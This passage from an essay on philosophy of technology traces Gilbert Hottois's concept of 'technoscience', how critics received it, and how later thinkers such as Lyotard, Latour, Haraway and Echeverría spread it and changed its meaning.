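Prudence is also hard to reconcile with black transcendence, because people cannot avoid a loss they cannot foresee. The two are compatible only if people can foresee the next steps well enough to refuse some of them, even though they know nothing about where the whole series leads.

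### Was the book technophobic?

Ellul's preface gave readers an obvious reason to take Hottois for an enemy of technology. Hottois later complained that the preface had distorted the book's meaning toward technophobia, and in *La technoscience* he called Ellul an archetype of the technophobic position. The 2018 edition appears to omit the preface. Its table of contents lists only a short notice and a foreword of about six pages before the first chapter, and doesn't mention Ellul.

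The preface is only partly to blame for that reading, though, because the book itself invites it by calling technique blind, mute and an-ethical. The book's safeguards are also all restrictions, so readers learn a good deal about when to refuse a technique but very little about when to want one. Vacca explains that technique has no principle of self-limitation, so the rule that protects ethicity has to supply one.

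Still, the charge of technophobia is mistaken. Hottois devoted a chapter to "philosophical technophobia", in which he tried to explain the attitude without endorsing it. Goffi describes Hottois's own attitude as resistance without illusions, and adds in a footnote that it is not technophobia. Missa, who was Hottois's student and later his colleague in Brussels, stresses Hottois's lifelong fascination with remaking human nature. The 1976 thesis ended by locating man's ultimate dignity in "the audacity and the risk" of denying his own nature. A technophobe would hardly have written that, and the 1984 criterion is consistent with it, since it allows any change to human beings that leaves them capable of ethics.

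### Who chooses among the possibilities?

In *La technoscience* Hottois also set out the case against the autonomy of technique. Phenomenologists such as Michel Henry consider it an illusion, because all science and technique come from living subjects. Philosophers influenced by the Frankfurt School, and sociologists who study how societies shape technology, suspect that people always want and plan technical development, and that talk of autonomy excuses those who profit from it. Ellul dismissed such critics as further examples of technical thinking, which does not answer their objections.

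By 2006 Hottois was describing technical development in a way that undermines the book's prediction more than any of these objections do. He wrote that science had opened up far more possibilities than there was money or people to pursue. The great majority of projects in areas such as space exploration, robotics, nuclear fusion, giant accelerators and nanotechnology would, he said, need investments far beyond the available means. Following the Spanish philosopher Javier Echeverría, he held that the choice among them falls to a "plural subject" of researchers, companies, investors, lawyers, politicians, consumers and citizens, who share no common criteria and are often in conflict. He even wrote that the future of the technosciences depends on their public image, a mixture of information and fantasy, which in the terms of the 1984 book means that signs help determine which techniques come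 to exist.

A choice made now changes what is possible later. A society that spends a century on one line of research trains different people and builds different machines than it would have otherwise, and it may never return to the alternatives. This answers a reply that a defender of the earlier book could make, that scarcity only causes delay and everything will get its turn over a million years.

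The idea of blind growth remains in a weaker form, in which each party knows what it wants but nobody decides on the total result. Hottois called this plural subject "largely unconscious", which is close to what he had said about technique. Unlike a mutation, however, people who act without coordination can reconsider and start to coordinate.

He hoped that ethics committees would help them do so. He had come to bioethics almost by accident. Missa recounts that the Belgian secretary of state for public health was preparing a national conference on bioethics for 1987 and needed a secular speaker, when only the Catholic universities had studied the subject in depth. Hottois accepted. He co-founded a bioethics research centre in Brussels in 1986 and was one of the most active members of Belgium's national committee from 1996 to 2010.

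A good committee, in his view, brings together scientists, lawyers, philosophers, theologians and representatives of society's different interests. It aims at what he called pragmatic consensus, in which members agree on a common rule but keep their different beliefs and can reopen the question later. If they cannot agree, they must at least state their reasons. This continues the prudence of the 1984 book, but relies on a procedure where the book relied on love. Hottois admitted that committees were no panacea, and according to Missa he had few illusions about controlling technoscience in a liberal society. A committee can recommend against an experiment, but it has much less influence over which permitted projects investors fund.

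### The afterword of 2017

In the sixteen-page afterword to the Vrin edition, Hottois listed under the heading "Consonances" the questions and criticisms that had not changed since 1984. According to Missa's account of Hottois's whole career, the ones that lasted were the question of what humanity will become in the very long run and the complaint that philosophers overrate language and neglect technique.

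The heading "Dissonances" covers the "essentialist and literary" style that Hottois later abandoned. Abandoning it changed his argument as well as his prose. The book treats Technique as one thing with one essence and one imperative, and only something of that kind could be autonomous. Once Hottois was writing about laboratories, patents and shareholders, he was no longer describing a single entity that could grow by itself.

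More than half of the afterword concerns transhumanism, the movement to extend human life and abilities through technology. Hottois's interest in the subject went back to his 1976 thesis, and he had already come round to a hopeful view of it in *La technoscience*. He imagined many future forms of humanity that would combine techniques and symbols in different ways, and he argued that without such ideas the species could expect only eventual physical destruction. In 1984 he had called the unlimited openness of the future black, but now it also gave him grounds for hope.

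He did not become a campaigner, however. In one heading of the afterword, he distances himself from transhumanism by referring to its "supposedly good will". This fits his old objection to Toffler, since good intentions are not enough when nobody can foresee the results. In the same year he published *Philosophie et idéologies trans/posthumanistes*, whose title separates the philosophy from the ideologies. In *Humain, transhumain*, a review of that book, Deprez (2018) places its analysis far from both technophobic reflexes and daydreams about artificial intelligence.

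## How did the word spread, and what did it come to mean?

Most readers learned the word "technoscience" from writers other than Hottois, and its meaning changed as it spread. He had used it for a science that operates on things, including human beings. In his own history of the term, Hottois names two Frenchmen, Jean-François Lyotard and Bruno Latour, as the main people who spread it.

### Lyotard and the modern project

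Lyotard (1924–1998), the philosopher who made "postmodern" a common word, first wrote about technoscience in an essay on what "postmodern" means, published in Italian in 1981 and in French in 1982. Hottois thinks Lyotard "probably" met the word in *L'inflation du langage* (1979). The dates are consistent with this, but he gives no further evidence.

Lyotard used the word to discuss what he called the modern project, Descartes's hope that people would become masters and possessors of nature. In the collection *Le postmoderne expliqué aux enfants* (1986), he argued that technoscience both fulfils this project and upsets it. It does give people mastery over nature, but that nature now includes their own nervous systems, genetic code and languages, so they are part of what they master. This is very close to Hottois's argument that technique can alter the being who was supposed to measure it.

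Lyotard himself added a political meaning to the word. He wrote of "capitalist technoscience" and thought its victory over every other goal proposed for human history was destroying the modern project while seeming to complete it. In 1984, Hottois saw the growth of technique as a kind of evolution, not as the victory of an economic system.

The two also reacted differently to the distant future. Lyotard's "A Postmodern Fable", in *Moralités postmodernes* (1993), tells of humans leaving the Earth. Hottois considered it the fullest expression of Lyotard's idea of technoscience, but complained that Lyotard found nothing in the prospect to help him live and hope, and instead took refuge in art and symbols. In a chapter of the same collection, François-David Sebbah, a French philosopher who has written at length on the term, finds Lyotard more ambivalent. He argues that for Lyotard the power of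 technoscience is also fragile, and that technoscience creates new kinds of experience.

The sources seem to disagree about when Lyotard began using the word. Bensaude Vincent and Loeve discuss his idea of technoscience under *La condition postmoderne* (1979), his report on knowledge in computerised societies. They say that technoscience there follows the norm of performativity, which values knowledge for its efficiency, and that it brings down the "grand narratives", such as the story of humanity freed by science. Hottois says that the word does not occur in the book. Both can be right, because Bensaude Vincent and Loeve quote no sentence containing the word and may be applying a later term to Lyotard's subject. The English edition of 1984 reprints the 1982 essay at the back, so an English reader may find "technoscience" in *The Postmodern Condition* even though Lyotard had not used it in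 the French original.

### Latour's science in the making

Latour's *Science in Action* (1987) is about how scientists and engineers work before their findings are settled. He used "technoscience" for everything tied to their results, "no matter how dirty, unexpected or foreign". He kept "science and technology", in quotation marks, for what remains once people have decided who was responsible for the outcome. If a laboratory develops a vaccine, for example, its technoscience includes the official who approved the grant, the company that supplied the mice, and the mice. Later histories of the "science" may include only two researchers and their discovery.

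Guchet stresses in *Les technosciences* that Latour was not replacing scientific explanations with social ones, since he refused to decide beforehand what belonged to science and what to society. Latour therefore used the word for a new way of looking at science of any period, whereas Hottois had used it to describe the science of his own time. Bensaude Vincent and Loeve point out that, on Latour's view, science has always been technoscience.

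Latour also brought back some of the focus on language that Hottois had wanted to get away from. In Hottois's summary, Latour's technosciences are contests of rhetoric, won by whoever gets a statement accepted as true. They are also networks of people, machines, animals, money and texts, mostly American and run like military campaigns. Much of this is not language, but success still depends on persuasion. In the encyclopedia entry *Technoscience*, Hottois remarked that Latour had built society, more than technology, into the idea of science.

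In a footnote to a 1995 French edition, Latour complained that followers of Heidegger had taken over the word "technoscience" and were lamenting science and technology without studying them. He wrote that he would use it only in the plural and "without any profound ontological connotation". In practice he had almost stopped using it. Hottois did not find it in Latour's next two books, and when Latour used it again in *Pandora's Hope* (1999), it referred to just one stage in a long history of mixtures between people and things.

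Hottois says that *Science in Action* appeared in French twenty years after the English original. This cannot be right, because he himself quotes the French edition of 1995. *Les technosciences* cites a French edition of 1989, so "twenty" is probably a mistake for "two".

### Haraway, Ihde and American science studies

Latour's book helped make "technoscience" a standard word in science and technology studies (STS), which studies how science and technology are made in practice and in society. The field's American society called its newsletter *Technoscience* from the late 1980s until 2004. By then few people connected the word with Hottois. He found two writers in 1995 who treated it as Latour's and another who credited Lyotard with inventing it in 1982.

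Donna Haraway, an American biologist and historian of science, rightly credited Latour with bringing the word into science studies. In *Modest_Witness@Second_Millennium* (1997), she wrote that the world of technoscience "extravagantly exceeds the distinction between science and society, subjects and objects". Her emblem for this is the cyborg, part machine and part organism. The book's full title also includes OncoMouse, the patented cancer mouse that Hottois took as an example of knowing by making. Haraway was more interested in how such a creature mixes biology with commerce and culture, and she wrote about it with much irony.

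Hottois agreed that science is entangled with politics, money and imagination, and he thought the word useful if it encouraged people to analyse these connections. But he added that people don't do science the way they do literature or politics. Some of Haraway's readers were ready to give up that distinction. He quotes one contributor to a 1996 collection who wrote that nothing is "clearly and distinctly describable as science or culture or technology".

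The American philosopher Don Ihde was closer to Hottois. In *Instrumental Realism* (1991), Ihde took the word from Latour but shared Hottois's complaint that philosophers of science looked only at language and theory. Ihde's alternative came from phenomenology, the philosophy of lived experience. He argued that scientists perceive with bodies and instruments, and that technology now drives science more than the reverse. Hottois, by contrast, had started from operations on things, including operations that change the person who perceives.

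Ihde also ran a research group on technoscience at Stony Brook, in New York State. With Evan Selinger he edited *Chasing Technoscience* (2003), which brought together Latour, Haraway, Ihde himself and Andrew Pickering, a physicist turned sociologist who barely used the word. Hottois found that all four believed that signs are material and that material things carry meaning. This contradicts the main thesis of *Le signe et la technique*, that sign and technique differ in kind, so the word had become a label for thinkers who denied the distinction it was coined to defend.

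### Echeverría and the end of Big Science

In Spanish, Javier Echeverría's *La revolución tecnocientífica* (2003) ties "technoscience" to a specific historical period, treating it as the successor to Big Science, the large state-funded research that grew out of the Second World War. The founding document of Big Science was *Science, the Endless Frontier*, a report that the engineer Vannevar Bush submitted to President Truman in 1945. In Bush's model, the state pays for free inquiry in universities, the research uncovers laws of nature, the laws lead to new products, and the products bring companies success and citizens jobs and comfort.

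Technoscience begins when that chain no longer describes how research works. According to Hottois's summary, critics in the 1960s attacked the alliance between science and the state, and in the Reagan years private companies took over much of the funding. Knowledge, which Bush had put near the start of the chain, became a means of making products that somebody already wanted. Echeverría also stressed computing, which he counted alongside private funding as a feature that distinguishes technoscience from Big Science.

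Hottois illustrated the change with two projects. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, was the model of Big Science. The Human Genome Project of the 1990s was the model of technoscience, with its mix of public and private money, its patents and its reliance on computers. Its first director, James Watson, set aside 5% of the budget for research on the project's ethical, legal and social implications.

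Echeverría's meaning is narrower than Hottois's original one. The physicists at Los Alamos transformed matter drastically, so they were practising technoscience by Hottois's 1976 standard, but they worked too early to count by Echeverría's. His version is easier to test, because historians can check who paid for research and who owned the results, but it explains less about what science is.

### Dictionaries and citations

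The word was common in French by the early 1990s, before Haraway's book appeared. Larousse added it to the *Grand Larousse universel*, a multi-volume encyclopedic dictionary, in 1992 and to the one-volume *Petit Larousse* in 1993, and several French books of those years had it in their titles. The dictionary entries alone are not enough to establish which of its meanings readers had in mind.

Dominique Raynaud, the philosopher who traced the English word back to the 1940s, produced the best-known figure on its later spread. According to Bensaude Vincent and Loeve, his 2015 critical note found that 41.69% of the citations using the word "technoscience" refer to Haraway's *Modest_Witness*. He based the study on Google's N-gram tool, which charts how often words occur in the books Google has scanned. The figure is a share of citations, and doesn't measure how much of the literature Haraway wrote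 or how many authors share her view.

Raynaud's 42% figure may also overstate her influence. Her book's subtitle is *Feminism and Technoscience*, so anyone who cites it in full uses the word, even if they don't use the idea. It is unclear from the report of his study whether Raynaud counted such references. If he did, part of the 42% reflects how well known the book is. Even so, a single book with that share had clearly come to dominate the word's circulation.

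Bensaude Vincent and Loeve add that Hottois turned to bioethics when he saw his word become a fashionable label for a vague mixture of science, utility and capitalism. The dates don't fit this account, since he co-founded his bioethics centre in 1986, a year before *Science in Action*, and used the word in a title again in 1996, in *Entre symboles et technosciences*.

### An accusation in France

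In France, meanwhile, the word had become a term of abuse. Guchet writes in *Les technosciences* that French speakers who use it usually mean that economic and industrial interests have come to dominate science. This meaning has little to do with technique itself, which was Hottois's subject. Guchet cites Sebbah's view that the word had come to matter more for the feelings it arouses than for any theory, and that journalists and activists used it more than philosophers of science did.

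Hottois objected in *Technoscience* that such critics see only domination and control in technoscience and overlook exploration and creativity. These critics usually take the Manhattan Project as the archetype of technoscience, whereas Echeverría holds that the project came before technoscience.

Some writers still use the word as an accusation. In 2026 the ecological publisher Wildproject published a new French translation of an essay by Haraway, in *Savoirs situés*. In their introduction, the editors say that political ecology had been criticising technoscience "and its world" since the 1960s. That is earlier than any known French use of the word, so the editors must be applying it in retrospect to older attacks on industrial society.

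Scientists never adopted the word "technoscience". They call their fields "biotechnology" or "materials science and engineering", and Bensaude Vincent and Loeve write that technoscience seems to be a practice without any declared practitioners. Part of the French complaint is accurate even though only outsiders use the label. Hottois described researchers who must promise profits or cures to get money for work they want to do for the sake of knowledge, and said that this fits the definition of alienation. He also noticed that these researchers learn to use their sponsors as much as their sponsors use them.

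### Is it a concept at all?

The philosopher Jean-Pierre Séris made the most searching criticism in *La technique* (1994), where he referred mainly to *Le signe et la technique* and assumed that Ellul had inspired it. Séris called "technoscience" an amalgam, a "crude and interested" fusion of two concepts that thinkers ought to keep apart. He argued that science pursues ideals, such as truth, that no result exhausts, whereas a technical task, such as building a bridge, can be finished. He feared that fusing the two would subordinate science to a series of limited tasks.

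Hottois thought this was the central issue. He replied that technical operation can have an infinite horizon of its own, because people can go on transforming reality and their own species without any final goal. The reply shows that technoscience need not be short-sighted, but it does not answer Séris, because an endless series of operations does not provide a standard of truth for judging each one. Hottois came closer to an answer when he accepted that research needs values such as objectivity, but that concession supports Séris's view that science has aims of its own.

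Raynaud more bluntly dismissed the word as a postmodernist buzzword in *Qu'est-ce que la technologie ?* (2016), according to Bensaude Vincent and Loeve. Many scholars in STS also see no need for a special name for science that depends on technical intervention, because they hold that all modern science does.

This second doubt is more serious because a word that covers all science adds nothing to "science", whereas a fashionable word may still mean something. Latour's usage has this problem, and so does Hottois's early usage wherever he speaks of the essence of modern science. Goffi's objection that scientific theories also explain things supports the doubt, since it implies that part of science is not technoscience.

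Those who wanted to rescue the term therefore had to say what it excludes. Sebbah began to do this in a 2010 book subtitled "An epistemological thesis or the devil's daughter?" He concluded that French philosophers of the previous thirty years had given the idea real theoretical content, even where they avoided the word.

In *Les technosciences*, Guchet defined technoscience as research organised on the model of economic processes, by which he meant more than industrial funding. He argues that in the 1920s advertisers stopped praising the product and began telling customers the "truth" about their own desires. Promoters of nanotechnology, which builds and manipulates things at the scale of atoms and molecules, now treat citizens similarly. They offer grand visions of the future and debates about values, but say little about what laboratories can actually do. Guchet wanted public debate to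 start from the objects and practices of the laboratory. He used the toxicity of nanoparticles as his test case because it is a political question that nobody can settle without studying the particles in detail.

His definition describes how institutions manage research and present it to the public, and would not by itself distinguish one kind of knowledge from another. Bensaude Vincent, Loeve and the German philosopher Alfred Nordmann tried to draw that distinction.

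### Technoscience as an ideal type

In *Les vertiges de la technoscience* (2009), Bensaude Vincent presented technoscience as a change of regime that required philosophers to rethink all the distinctions on which scientific discovery had rested. Reviewing the book in *Technosciences, un nouveau régime ?* (2010), Jullien objected that this view gave in rather too quickly to the mirages of postmodernism. From 2010 to 2014, Bensaude Vincent worked with Loeve, Nordmann and Astrid Schwarz on a French-German project about the objects of technoscience. They reached a more cautious position, treating technoscience as an ideal type, a deliberately sharpened picture that helps sort real cases, none of which need match it exactly. In their usage, the term no longer implies that a new age has replaced science, and they allow that eighteenth-century chemistry may already fit it.

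In their chapter, Bensaude Vincent and Loeve contrast two ideal types, "science" and "technoscience". In the first, researchers keep their distance from the world and aim at true statements about it, and science and technology interact but remain distinct. In the second, science and technology are inseparable, and researchers aim to show that they can make or control something. A scientific object is what remains after researchers have separated a fact from the apparatus and interests around it. An object is technoscientific when that separation "proves impossible or unnecessary".

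Their example is the scanning tunnelling microscope, which IBM researchers invented in 1981. It holds a very fine metal tip less than a billionth of a metre above a surface and applies a small voltage, which makes electrons cross the gap. Because the current drops sharply as the gap widens, the instrument can trace the surface atom by atom. It works more like a finger than an eye. Nordmann calls this a "collapse of distance", since the usual scientific ideal of objectivity requires observers to stand back from what they observe. The tip can also move atoms. In 1989, Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer used one at IBM to spell the company's initials with 35 xenon atoms. Their result was a new ability to position single atoms, rather than the confirmation of a theory.

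Bensaude Vincent and Loeve regard such a proof of principle as knowledge in its own right, about what is possible. An engineer would see it as a first step towards a product, but technoscientific researchers often stop there and publish. They also treat failure differently. In 2000 the biologists Michael Elowitz and Stanislas Leibler built a genetic circuit that was supposed to oscillate independently of the cell around it, but random noise and the host cell interfered. A scientist testing a hypothesis might have counted that as a refutation, but Elowitz went on to study what noise does in living cells.

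Such examples are a better answer to Séris than the one Hottois gave. Synthetic biologists who try to build a minimal cell want a standard frame for useful functions, but they also want to learn how life could have begun, which is as open-ended a question as any in science. They like to quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who wrote, "What I cannot create, I do not understand."

The microscope gives weaker support to the claim that technoscience is distinguished by its objects. In 1983 its inventors used it to map the atoms on a silicon surface, whose arrangement physicists had long disputed, and the result was a fact about silicon in the old sense. Research of either ideal type can use the same instrument and even study the same atoms. Whether it is "unnecessary" to separate the fact from the apparatus depends on what the researchers want to achieve, so the distinction rests partly on their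 aims, and not only on objects as the definition claims. Even with that correction, "technoscience" contrasts with "science", which it did not in Latour's use. Theories also keep a place in the ideal type "science", so Goffi's objection no longer applies.

The ideal type leaves out much of what Hottois first meant by the word, including the cosmic future with which he had begun in 1976. He remarked that technoscience studies rarely look beyond the social and political questions of the near future. Among the writers who passed the word on, Lyotard came closest to the cosmic theme, in a fable in which he found no hope.
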